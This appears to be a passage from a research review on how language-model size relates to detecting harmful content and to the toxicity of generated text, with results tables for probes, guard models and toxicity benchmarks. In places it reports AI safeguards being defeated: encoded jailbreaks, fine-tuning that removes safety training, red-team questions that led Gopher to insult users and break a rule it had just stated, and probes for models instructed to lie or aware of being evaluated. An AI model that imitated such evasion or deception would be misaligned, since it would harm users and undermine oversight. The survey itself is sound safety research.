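| Task | A | α | Error after doubling the size | Size increase that halves the error | B |
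|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | × 0.75 | 5 times | 112 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | × 0.75 | 5 times | 1,326 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | × 0.86 | 25 times | 3,427 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | × 0.87 | 28 times | 2,135 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | × 0.88 | 39 times | 111 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | × 0.89 | 72 times | 2,388 |

General harm has the lowest error at 1B and the steepest improvement. The fitted error falls from about 0.07 at 0.5B to 0.009 at 72B, which corresponds to AUROC rising from 0.93 to 0.99. Reaching an error of 0.10 took 560,000 labels on the 0.5B model, 920 on the 7B and 120 on the 72B. This is strong evidence that larger Qwen2.5 models represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests more clearly. B is less reliable here than for truth judgement, because the error falls more gradually with extra labels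 than the formula allows.

Much of the benefit of size disappears when the same requests are written as jailbreaks. The exponent drops by half, and the fitted error at 72B is about 0.07 instead of 0.009. One in five of these examples encodes the request, for instance by replacing letters with numbers, so the model has to decode the words before it can classify the request.

Detecting a policy violation requires a different kind of fine distinction, which is whether a particular rule covers the content. Each pair shows the same content with two different rules, such as advice on breaking into an ex-partner's social media account with a rule on cybercrime and then with a rule on physical harm. Because the content is equally harmful in both cases, a probe that detected only harm would score no better than chance. Model size helps much less with this distinction. Even the 72B model needed 88,000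 labels to reach an error of 0.10, and the exponent was lower still in Gemma 4, at 0.04.

The models also lie further from the fitted line on this task, by 0.016 on average compared with 0.005 to 0.010 on the other five. Wu and Wei suggest that noisy labels may be the cause. The labels come from majority votes by human annotators, lists of categories attached to each item, or panels of language models. When a label comes from a list, a clause counts as not violated if its category is missing, even though the list may omit a category that applies.

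Wrong labels are unlikely to fully explain why the error falls so slowly. They would produce a permanent minimum error, but when Wu and Wei fitted equations that allow for one, they estimated it at no more than 0.002 for policy violation, with an interval reaching 0.023. Models may just improve more slowly with size at applying a written rule to a text than at spotting a harmful request.

### Differences between model families

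On truth judgement, the benefit of a larger model depends heavily on its family. The last column is calculated from each family's fitted line.

| Family | Models | Largest size ÷ smallest | Error after doubling the size | Fitted error at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | × 0.76 | 0.057 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 6.1 | × 0.79 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | × 0.86 | 0.094 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 4.4 | × 0.89 | 0.106 |
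| Ministral 3 | 3 | 3.6 | × 0.93 | 0.086 |

An 8B model on the Qwen3.5 line would have about the same error as the 72B Qwen2.5 model. Whatever the Qwen Team changed between the two generations reduced error on this task about as much as a ninefold increase in parameters would.

Training data may explain why the families differ, since Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts showed that the corpus can affect recognition. But Wu and Wei did not test this explanation, and the families also differ in architecture, number of training tokens and training method. For example, a small model trained to imitate a larger one might resemble it more than its size would suggest, which would flatten the family's trend with size.

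The best hint about the effect of data comes from their probes of partly trained OLMo 3 models, which used the last-token probe on truth judgement. In the 7B model, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, about 1.4 million steps in. The second stage took only 48,000 steps and cut the error to 0.105. Developers often switch to a more selective mix of text late in pretraining, but they usually lower the learning rate as well, so this drop can't be attributed to the data alone. The probes do show that parameter count isn't the only factor, because the 32B model had an error of 0.177 after 15,000 steps, worse than the 7B model at the end of its first stage.

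Some of the gap between families may also be due to chance. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to only three neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes at a time, α ranged from 0.10 to 0.28. Ministral 3, with three sizes and an α of 0.104, falls just inside that range, so its shallow slope could come from having so few models so close in size. The steeper slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 are harder to attribute to chance, because they exceed those of every comparable run of Qwen2.5 models.

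Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that the directions in a model's activations that mark different categories of harm are further apart in Qwen2 and Llama 3 than in earlier models. They suggest that more capable models may have a finer-grained understanding of harm. More varied training text would explain the difference equally well.

### Other probe studies across sizes

Pythia models are trained on the same text, so probing them comes closer to testing the effect of size alone. Two studies did this for properties other than harm. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) looked for signs in the activations that a model knows a fact, and found that probes improved with each increase in size across four models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether a probe could recover which items a prompt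 had linked together. Accuracy was near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, and roughly constant across sizes from 1 billion up. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't always follow a smooth power law, even when the training data is constant.

Studies disagree on how evaluation awareness, a model's internal sense of whether it is being tested, changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it follows a power law across 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27B to 70B parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested that claim on 11 models and could not confirm it. Within Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the best probe's AUROC either fell as models grew or went up and down. One possible reason is that a trend line fitted across several families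 reflects differences between them as well as the effect of size. Wu and Wei's result is less vulnerable to this problem because they fitted each family separately.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents the most serious challenge for harm itself. It tested probes on seven chat models from 4B to 72B parameters. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they had trained on, but they failed badly on unfamiliar datasets, and larger models didn't help. A probe trained on one set of harmful questions flagged 29% of the harmful requests in a different set when used on Llama 3.1 8B, and a probe on the 70B version flagged 13%.

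Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on three of the models still classified between 63% and 92% of these as harmful. Most of these mistakes disappeared when the team reworded the innocent requests, so the probes had evidently learned how harmful requests tend to be phrased.

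This is good evidence against trusting a probe's score on an easy dataset, but weaker evidence about what the models represent. The harmless training examples were ordinary instructions, so the probes could separate them from the harmful questions by phrasing alone. Minimal pairs remove most of that shortcut. The choice of threshold may also explain part of the failure. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold chosen on one dataset does not carry over to another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

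*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can reverse how probe performance changes with model size. Kumar trained probes to detect when a Gemma 3 chat model had been told to lie. On ordinary text, the AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size from 1B to 27B. When the models answered in unusual styles, such as pirate speech or formal academic prose, the probes did worse on larger models and fell to chance at 27B. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on four others. The average AUROC recovered to 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B, so the larger model had represented the difference even when the original probes failed to detect it.

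Wu and Wei's datasets only partly test this kind of transfer. They test the truth probes on types of fact that were absent from the training data. They test the general harm probes on new pairs, but Claude wrote these to the same instructions as the training pairs, so the very low errors on that task may not hold for requests from real users.

### Information that a model represents but does not use

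A probe shows what information can be read from a model's activations, but the model does not always act on that information. The 20 base models that Wu and Wei probed had not been trained to refuse requests, so they could clearly represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests without acting on it.

Post-training seems to build on this information more than create it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared three base models with their safety-trained versions. Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the safety-trained ones. Wu and Wei found a similar modest gain on truth judgement, where the error in the Qwen2.5 chat models was 0.60 to 0.87 times that of the base models. The error fell with model size at about the same rate in both.

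A model can also keep its internal representation of harm after its safe behaviour breaks down. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* examined models after an attack that undoes safety training by fine-tuning on a small number of examples. Probes trained on the intact Llama models still had an AUROC of 0.892 to 0.997 on the attacked models.

A probe also learns from up to a million labelled examples that specify which distinction to look for. Someone who asks the model whether a request is harmful supplies no such examples, so the model's answer could be much less accurate than the probe's. The information is also more scattered in small models. With a million labels, CC++ beat the last-token probe by 0.08 AUROC on truth judgement at 0.5B, but by less than 0.005 at 32B and 72B. In the larger models, nearly all the information the probe needed was in one layer at the end of the prompt,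 where later layers could in principle use it to produce an answer.

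## Model size and accuracy in labelling harmful text

People who need to sort harmful text from harmless text usually ask a model for a label or use a model already trained for the task. Few train a probe. When a model is simply asked, a larger one is usually more accurate, sometimes by a wide margin. Training a small model on labelled examples closes most of this gap, at least on the tests researchers have used.

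### Labelling from a handful of examples

In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of models across a wide range of sizes. They tested DeepMind's Gopher family, six base models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters. All six trained on 300 billion tokens from the same English collection of web pages, books, news and code.

The task was to label comments from CivilComments, a public dataset of online comments with toxicity labels. Each prompt began with a few labelled comments, half of them toxic. After every comment came a question asking whether it contained "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable language", and then the answer, yes or no. The last comment had no answer. Instead of letting the model write one, Rae and colleagues took the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the next token and turned them into a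 score:

toxicity score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

With 20 examples in the prompt, the 280B model reached an AUROC of about 0.76 on 10,000 new comments. The smaller models scored around 0.5 or lower, no better than guessing. Even the largest model performed much worse than classifiers trained specifically to detect toxicity.

These scores may understate how well the small models recognise toxic text. To label a comment correctly, a model has to tell toxic comments from ordinary ones, but it also has to work out from a handful of examples what the question is and how to answer it. The ability to learn from examples also depends on size. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, ten examples raised the 280B model's accuracy from 29.5% to 43.7% but made almost no difference to the 1.4B and 7.1B models. Some of the improvement in labelling toxicity therefore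 probably comes from larger models being better at learning from examples in general.

However, the Gopher results, like Pythia's, may understate the effect of size, because the 280B model was trained on only about one token per parameter and the 44M model on about 6,800. The family also has no models between 7.1B and 280B, the range where most current open models fall.

### Labels for emotional risk

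Small models have improved a lot since Gopher. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) tested four Llama 3 chat models on text about mental health. They collected 15,869 posts from public datasets on stress, depression and similar topics, and had GPT-3.5 write three versions of each. The safe version was hopeful or supportive, the borderline version expressed distress or despair without explicit harm, and the unsafe version added something concrete, such as a weapon, a drug or an act of self-harm. Because all three versions come from the same post, telling them apart requires finer distinctions than sorting unrelated texts would.

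In one task, the models labelled each text as safe, borderline or unsafe. In the other, they sorted unsafe texts into six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Some categories had very few texts, so the team repeated the second task five times on the three largest (drugs, suicide and self-harm, and violence and hate). The table gives accuracy.

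| Task | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, no examples | 49.5% | 50.9% | 48.7% | 66.1% |
| Three labels, with examples | 80.3% | 78.0% | 80.6% | 87.4% |
| Six categories, no examples | 0% | 29.0% | 43.2% | 58.2% |
| Six categories, with examples | 20.6% | 48.6% | 67.2% | 73.5% |
| Three largest categories, no examples | 0% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 65.9% |
| Three largest categories, with examples | 33.3% | 64.7% | 75.7% | 83.9% |
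| Three largest categories, after fine-tuning | 86% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

On the three-label task, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, the three smaller models scored about the same without examples, and the 70B model scored clearly higher. Three examples per label raised every model's accuracy by 21 to 32 points and cut the 70B model's lead over the 1B model from 17 points to 7. The 1B model with examples was more accurate than the 70B model without them.

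Model size made more difference to the finer categories. The 1B model scored 0%, which is worse than guessing, so it probably failed to follow the instructions or called every text safe. Its score of 33.3% with examples isn't much better. It labelled every suicide and self-harm text correctly and none of the drug or violence texts, as a model would if it gave that label to every text.

Fine-tuning made the 1B model much more accurate. The team trained a small set of added weights in one pass through the data, and the model then averaged 86% on the three largest categories. This was slightly above the 70B model with examples in its prompt, and the 1B model used less than a twentieth of the memory. But the 70B model was still better at labelling text about suicide and self-harm, which would matter to a mental-health service. It got about 96% right, while the fine-tuned 1B model got 81%.

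The comparison is also not quite fair to the 70B model, which had no fine-tuning. But the result does show that training on labelled data can make up for having far fewer parameters on this task. DistilBERT, which is older and much smaller than any of the Llama models, averaged 84% after training on the same kind of data. Pinzuti and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 may have left stylistic traces in the safe and unsafe versions, and a trained model could learn to recognise those traces instead of the risk.

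Possible errors in the labels also make the highest scores harder to interpret. For the journal version, *Comparative performance of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025), three trainee psychotherapists checked 210 of the texts and agreed with about 85% of GPT-3.5's labels. A model that scores 87% may therefore agree with GPT-3.5 more often than with a clinician. The journal version also reports nearly identical trends in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to Llama.

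### Guard models in several sizes

A guard model is trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, usually so that a developer can run it alongside a chat model. Several developers have each released a guard model in different sizes with the same safety training, so the sizes can be compared.

In *ShieldGemma*, Google's ShieldGemma Team (2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2 chat models of 2B, 9B and 27B parameters on 10,500 examples. The paper reports each model's F1 at its best threshold, so differences in how readily the models flag text have little effect on the comparison. Averaged over four tests, F1 rose from 0.771 for the 2B model to 0.774 for the 9B and 0.781 for the 27B, a gain of about 0.01 for a thirteenfold increase in size.

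The team also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, covers all thresholds. On ToxicChat, a public test of 10,000 prompts, this area rose from 0.778 at 2B to 0.811 at 27B. On the other three tests, the 2B and 27B models scored within 0.004 of each other.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes models of 0.6B, 4B and 8B parameters trained on about 1.19 million examples. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context or on the policy in force. Strict mode counts these cases as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The table gives F1 for English prompts and includes two ShieldGemma models that Qwen Team ran on the same tests. The last column is a plain average over all seven tests in the report, calculated separately for each mode.

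| Guard model | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | WildGuardTest | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.694 | 0.821 | 0.703 | 0.542 | 0.704 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.729 | 0.805 | 0.690 | 0.543 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.908 | 0.877 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, loose | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.769 | 0.851 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 0.695 | 0.683 | 0.908 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
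| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 0.828 | 0.807 | 0.763 | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.914 | 0.889 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.828 | 0.813 | 0.760 | 0.856 | 0.863 |

Qwen Team's published averages are higher, at 0.881, 0.893 and 0.900, because they use whichever mode did better on each test. Users have to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels. With the mode fixed, going from 0.6B to 8B raises the average by less than 0.02.

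On individual tests, the choice of mode affects accuracy far more than model size does. Switching the 8B model from strict to loose raises its F1 on ToxicChat by 0.14 and lowers it on Aegis by 0.15. The two tests evidently have different boundaries between safe and unsafe, so no single threshold suits both. Training data can also move the threshold. When Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples in a training set, the resulting model reclassified some borderline cases from unsafe to safe.

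The 0.6B Qwen3Guard scores almost 0.15 higher on average than the 27B ShieldGemma, which is 45 times larger. This may be because Qwen3Guard had more than 100 times as many training examples, or because the two teams trained their models to look for different things. ShieldGemma's six types of harm do not include theft, hacking, privacy or copyright, all of which Qwen3Guard's policy covers. On the OpenAI Moderation test, whose categories are mostly sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, the 27B ShieldGemma scores higher than the 0.6B Qwen3Guard in both modes.

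The kind of training examples matters as well as the number. The ShieldGemma Team started with 134,000 examples, used an older Gemma model to find the ones it couldn't classify confidently, and had people label mostly those. The 9B ShieldGemma had about as much training data as the first Llama Guard, Meta's 7B guard model, yet its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.108 higher on average across two outside tests. Harder and more varied examples may be the reason. A better base model could also explain the difference, since Llama Guard was built on the older Llama 2.

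Developers have focused on increasing training data rather than model size. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists 13,997 training examples for the first Llama Guard in 2023 and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026. That is about 200 times as many examples, yet the larger version of YuFeng-XGuard, with 8 billion parameters, is about the same size as the first Llama Guard.

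### Why trained models differ so little

These flat scores are surprising because larger models kept a clear advantage in the probe results, even with a million labels. The tests are probably part of the reason, since Wu and Wei found that single words give away the answer in many public safety datasets. Disagreement about where harm begins also limits every model's score, and the best guard models may already be close to that limit on some tests.

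Small guard models also benefit from large ones through their training labels. Qwen Team labelled most of its training data by taking votes among several of its chat models, including one with 235 billion parameters, and then used a 32B model to correct mistakes. On human-labelled examples, the voting method reached an F1 above 0.9. A 0.6B guard model trained on these labels learns to imitate the judgement of models up to about 390 times its size, so its good scores don't show that accurate labelling is possible without large models.

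Qwen Team also wrote pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, to stop the guard from treating harmless words as signs of danger. Its example pairs a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake. A single noun still shows which prompt is unsafe, so this pair is much easier to label than the two printer requests, where both nouns name a kind of printed note.

Large models are less dependable when judging how harmful a text is. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) prompted three small models to produce discriminatory, offensive or otherwise harmful text and had people rank the results. Three leading large models then annotated the same outputs, and their agreement with the human rankings was low to moderate. Ranking offensive texts is harder than applying a yes-or-no policy, and people often disagree about the rankings.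 The study didn't test small models as judges, so larger ones may still be the better choice.

Size alone seems to do little to make a classifier robust against people who manipulate text to evade it, but larger models gain more from training against such manipulation.

### Confidence and accuracy

As a model grows, its predictions can become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about political bias, provides data for comparing confidence with accuracy. The researchers asked four Gemma 3 and four Qwen3 chat models whether texts were hate speech against a named group. The 13,320 texts were spread evenly over ten groups, and half were hateful. The researchers varied the wording and context of the prompt and recorded the probability each model gave that a text was hateful.

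In Gemma 3, the total standard deviation of these probabilities fell steadily with size, from 0.43 at 1B to 0.23 at 27B. Qwen3 showed no such trend, with values of 0.37 at 4B, 0.41 at 8B, 0.29 at 14B and 0.38 at 32B.

Despite its name, the total spread is not simply a measure of how far apart a model places different texts. Its largest component is what Debevc and colleagues call intrinsic blur, which reflects how undecided the model is about each one. If a model gives a text the probability p of being hateful, the corresponding standard deviation is

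√(p(1 − p))

Intrinsic blur is 0.5 when a model gives an answer a probability of 0.5, 0.3 when the probability is 0.9 and 0.1 when it is 0.99. It fell from 0.33 to 0.20 between the smallest and largest Gemma models, so most of the drop in spread came from more decided answers. The smallest Gemma was also unusually sensitive to the phrasing of the instruction, which alone accounted for a standard deviation of 0.22 in its predictions, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 in the other seven models.

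A confident answer can still be wrong. A model that gave every text a probability of 0.99 would have very little blur, but it would be wrong about half of this test set and its AUROC would be 0.5. Pushing all of a model's probabilities further from 0.5 makes it look more confident but doesn't change its AUROC, because the texts stay in the same order.

The table gives the accuracy results, averaged over the ten groups from the scores for each group.

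| Model | AUROC | Hateful texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.52 | 65% | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.59 | 61% | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.66 | 63% | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 74% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.60 | 33% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 70% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.67 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 71% | 0.65 |

Larger models separate hateful from harmless text better in both families. In Gemma 3, spread fell as this separation improved, but spread is not a reliable sign of how well a model separates the two. Qwen3's 14B and 32B models have almost the same AUROC although their spreads are 0.29 and 0.38, and its 4B and 8B models have equal AUROC but different spreads.

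F1 would mislead in a different way, by ranking Gemma 3 1B, which is barely better than guessing, above Qwen3 14B, which is clearly better. The 14B model scores lower because it flags fewer texts, missing half of the hateful ones at the standard threshold of 0.5. Flagging every text in this test set would give an F1 of 0.67, equal to that of the best model in the table.

### Harmless text about particular groups

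Greater model size improves accuracy more for texts about some groups than others. Between Gemma 3 1B and 27B, AUROC rose by 0.22 for texts about Latinx people but by 0.09 for texts about women. Each of the eight models did worst on texts about either women or Black people, and best on texts about either LGBTQ+ people or Christians.

A good AUROC for a group can still come with a great many false positives. Because the test set has equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts for each group, the false positive rate follows from the precision and recall that Debevc and colleagues report:

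false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For texts about LGBTQ+ people, Gemma 3 27B has a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.59, which gives a false positive rate of about 67%. The 1B model catches much less of the hate against this group, with a recall of 0.67, but it also wrongly flags fewer of the harmless texts, about 57%. The 27B model's false positive rate is about 63% for texts about Black people and 25% for texts about Christians.

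Rae and colleagues saw a similar problem in the 280B Gopher model. It had trouble telling harmless comments about Muslims from toxic comments about other subjects, and tended to mark the harmless ones as toxic. It also missed toxic comments about atheists.

Models may be reacting to the mere mention of a group, as some toxicity classifiers do. Alternatively, the harmless texts about some groups may be harder to label, perhaps because they contain more reclaimed slurs or quoted insults. Scores for whole groups can't separate these explanations, but minimal pairs, texts that differ only in the group mentioned, could. In either case, raising the threshold would reduce false positives but miss more hate. At the standard threshold, a forum that relied on Gemma 3 27B would wrongly remove two out of three harmless posts like those in the LGBTQ+ part of the test.

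## Model size and the toxicity of generated text

Larger models are usually better at labelling abuse, but they can also write more of it. A base model continues a prompt with text that would plausibly follow it in the training corpus, so it often follows an insult with another insult. A larger model predicts text more accurately, so it should match the tone of the prompt more closely. If this explanation is right, toxicity should rise with model size when the prompt is toxic but not when it is harmless.

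Rae and colleagues show how all six Gopher models continue the same prompt. The prompt calls an American politician a racist and a sexist, and Perspective API scores it 0.86 for toxicity. The 44M model produces a muddled story about a campaign worker and Chelsea Clinton, which scores 0.10. The 117M model describes the politician as a comedian and fashion designer (0.12). The 1.4B model continues with similar accusations (0.59), and the 280B model adds three more and keeps attacking the same man to the end. The smallest models write less toxic text here because they stray from the topic of the prompt. This is only one example, but averages over thousands of prompts mostly show the same pattern.

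### Gopher with and without a prompt

Rae and colleagues gave the models about 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and sampled 25 continuations of each, up to 100 tokens long. At every size, more toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations. The increase was steeper in larger models, up to about 7.1B parameters, where the effect levelled off. The continuations were almost always less toxic on average than their prompts.

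The team also sampled 25,000 texts from each model without a prompt. These texts had an average toxicity between 0.072 and 0.079 at every model size, slightly below the training text's 0.098. The table gives the expected maximum toxicity over 25 samples. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Gopher model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Toxic minus non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
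| 44M | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 117M | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 417M | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 1.4B | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 7.1B | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 280B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

Rae and colleagues describe unprompted toxicity as falling with model size, but nearly all of the drop is between the 1.4B and 7.1B models. The two largest models were also trained with batches at least eight times as large as the smaller models' and stored their weights at lower precision, so size may not be the only cause.

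Neither of the prompted columns shows a clear trend, although the same paper found that larger models follow toxic prompts more closely. One likely reason is that taking the worst of 25 samples hides changes in the typical one. Even the 44M model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 85% of the toxic prompts, which leaves little room for an increase. If every continuation had a 10% chance of being toxic, about 93% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Doubling that chance to 20% would raise the figure only to 99.6%.

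The difference between the two prompted columns is more informative. It grows from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.32 or 0.33 in the two largest, as expected if larger models follow their prompts more closely. But the growth is small, and most of it comes in the same step between 1.4B and 7.1B.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) tested base models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters on 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts. The average toxicity of all continuations rose steadily with model size, but the expected maximum toxicity and the toxicity probability did not change smoothly. The scores formed a low cluster and a high cluster, and larger models wrote more continuations in the high one. Each shift toward the high cluster raises the average, but the maximum changes only when the score of the most toxic continuation does. *Predictability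 and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports the same smooth rise, but in the same family of models, so it is not independent confirmation.

In Askell and colleagues' results, toxicity also rose with model size after non-toxic prompts, which seems to contradict the explanation that larger models simply match the tone of their prompts. However, half of the 100,000 sentences in RealToxicityPrompts are toxic, while Gehman and colleagues count only about 22,000 toxic prompts, so at least 28,000 of the non-toxic prompts must be the first halves of toxic sentences. A model that predicts text better might pick up on where such a sentence is heading.

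### The Pythia comparison

The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so comparing them shows the effect of size more clearly. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on 5,000 English prompts. Its prompts are the first halves of web documents and average about 400 tokens, so they influence the tone of the continuation much more than the half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts do. Each model wrote ten continuations per prompt, each up to 512 tokens long, and Perspective API scored them for toxicity.

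| Pythia model | Average toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.210 | 37.5% |
| 160M | 0.249 | 43.0% |
| 410M | 0.295 | 46.7% |
| 1B | 0.312 | 48.7% |
| 1.4B | 0.318 | 48.5% |
| 2.8B | 0.323 | 48.6% |
| 6.9B | 0.328 | 49.7% |
| 12B | 0.328 | 49.3% |

Average toxicity rises by more than half between the models with 70M and 12B parameters, and 86% of that increase occurs by 1B. Jain and colleagues place the plateau near 2.8B. They also report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, as at least 0.3 between the 70M model and each model of 1B or more, and at most 0.1 between 2.8B and 12B. The published averages and standard deviations give a d of about 0.5 between 70M and 12B, and 0.02 between 2.8B and 12B.

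This is good evidence that size alone can make a base model's text more toxic. It also suggests the effect is slight at the sizes people mostly use now. However, the larger models had few training tokens for their size, and toxicity might have kept rising if they had trained for longer.

Jain and colleagues suggest instead that the increase occurs because toxic text is rare in the corpus and only models above about 1B parameters have the capacity to learn it, much as larger models memorise more. If so, larger models should also write more toxic text without a prompt, but the larger Gopher models did not. However, Gopher is a different model family trained on different text, and the Pythia averages combine toxic and harmless prompts, so these results don't rule out either explanation.

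The increase in toxicity with model size is visible only within a model family. Across all the base models that Jain and colleagues tested, the correlation between parameter count and toxicity was 0.015, practically zero. Differences between families, including their training text, evidently outweigh the effect of size.

A small model can also get a low toxicity score because its output is poor. Among the multilingual models in the same study, BLOOMZ 560M had the lowest average toxicity. Its continuations averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Jain and colleagues suspect that it scored low because its continuations were short and of poor quality.

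### How an instruction changes the trend

If larger models follow their context more closely, a polite context should make them more polite. Rae and colleagues tested this by placing a description of a conversation between Gopher and a user before each input, with instructions for the model to be respectful, polite and inclusive. They also rewrote the RealToxicityPrompts openings as questions from the user.

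With this dialogue prompt, toxicity no longer rose with model size. From 117M upwards it tended to fall slightly, except after the most toxic questions. For inputs scoring above 0.66, the larger models were about as toxic as the 44M model, whereas without the dialogue prompt they were much more toxic. The questions replaced the original half-sentences, so part of the change could come from the new format.

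Askell and colleagues found a similar reversal when they gave models fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. When prompts were toxic, the conversations reduced average toxicity more in larger models, and the bigger reductions appeared at about 12B parameters. Fine-tuning the models to behave as if the conversations were present worked about as well.

The conversations set a polite tone, but they also included a direct request. In the final exchange, the user asked for help completing the sentence in a non-toxic way, and the assistant began its reply by promising a harmless completion. The result therefore shows that larger models are better at following a direct request as well as at imitating polite examples. In smaller models, the expected maximum toxicity after toxic prompts rose when the conversations were added.

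The toxicity score was also easily distorted. Models often went on to write the user's next message, typically a cheerful thank-you, and this lowered the score by more than the conversations did, so Askell and colleagues had to block the models from starting a new user turn.

A shorter instruction did not have the same effect in *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first LLaMA models. *LLaMA* tested all 100,000 prompts with and without an opening line that asked for a "polite, respectful, and unbiased" completion. Toxicity rose with model size in both cases, especially with the polite instruction. The instruction reduced the 33B model's average from 0.107 to 0.087 but raised the 65B model's from 0.128 to 0.141. The trend may differ because a single sentence gives a base model less information about what should follow than a whole conversation does. In ordinary web text, a request for politeness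 might well come just before something rude.

Provocative questions can easily get around even a long dialogue prompt. Rae and colleagues describe a parallel study in which Gopher generated questions designed to provoke its dialogue version. The answers included insults to the user and discriminatory jokes from the training data. Sometimes the model mentioned the rule against a behaviour and then broke it.

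### Chat models and newer families

Post-training lowers toxicity much more reliably than it changes how toxicity varies with model size. Jain and colleagues compared three sizes of two post-trained families, Meta's Llama 2-Chat and the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 2-DPO, in five European languages. Llama 2-Chat's average toxicity was about 0.095 at 7B, 0.078 at 13B and 0.088 at 70B. Tulu 2-DPO's was about 0.101, 0.110 and 0.108 at the same sizes. All differences involving a 70B model had a Cohen's d below 0.15, so neither family shows a meaningful trend.

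Several factors could obscure the effect of size in these models. Jain and colleagues suggest that developers may tune the settings less carefully for small models, or train them with reward models built around the output of larger models. Small models may also unlearn harmful behaviour less easily.

Post-training mainly weakens the link between toxic prompts and toxic replies. In the base models that Jain and colleagues tested, the correlation between prompt toxicity and continuation toxicity was 0.65. In models trained on human or AI preferences, it was 0.49 overall but only 0.16 for highly toxic prompts. These models still follow the tone of mild prompts fairly well, but they mostly stop giving toxic replies to highly toxic prompts.

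Later base models also tend to produce toxic text when given toxic prompts. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested seven models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On toxic prompts, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a toxicity probability of 98.8%, compared with 62.8% for its instruction-tuned version. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 99.5% and 79.3%. The one larger model, Mistral's 8x7B, scored 87.0%, lower than the 7B base model. This is weak evidence about the effect of size because 8x7B also has a different architecture, a mixture of experts.

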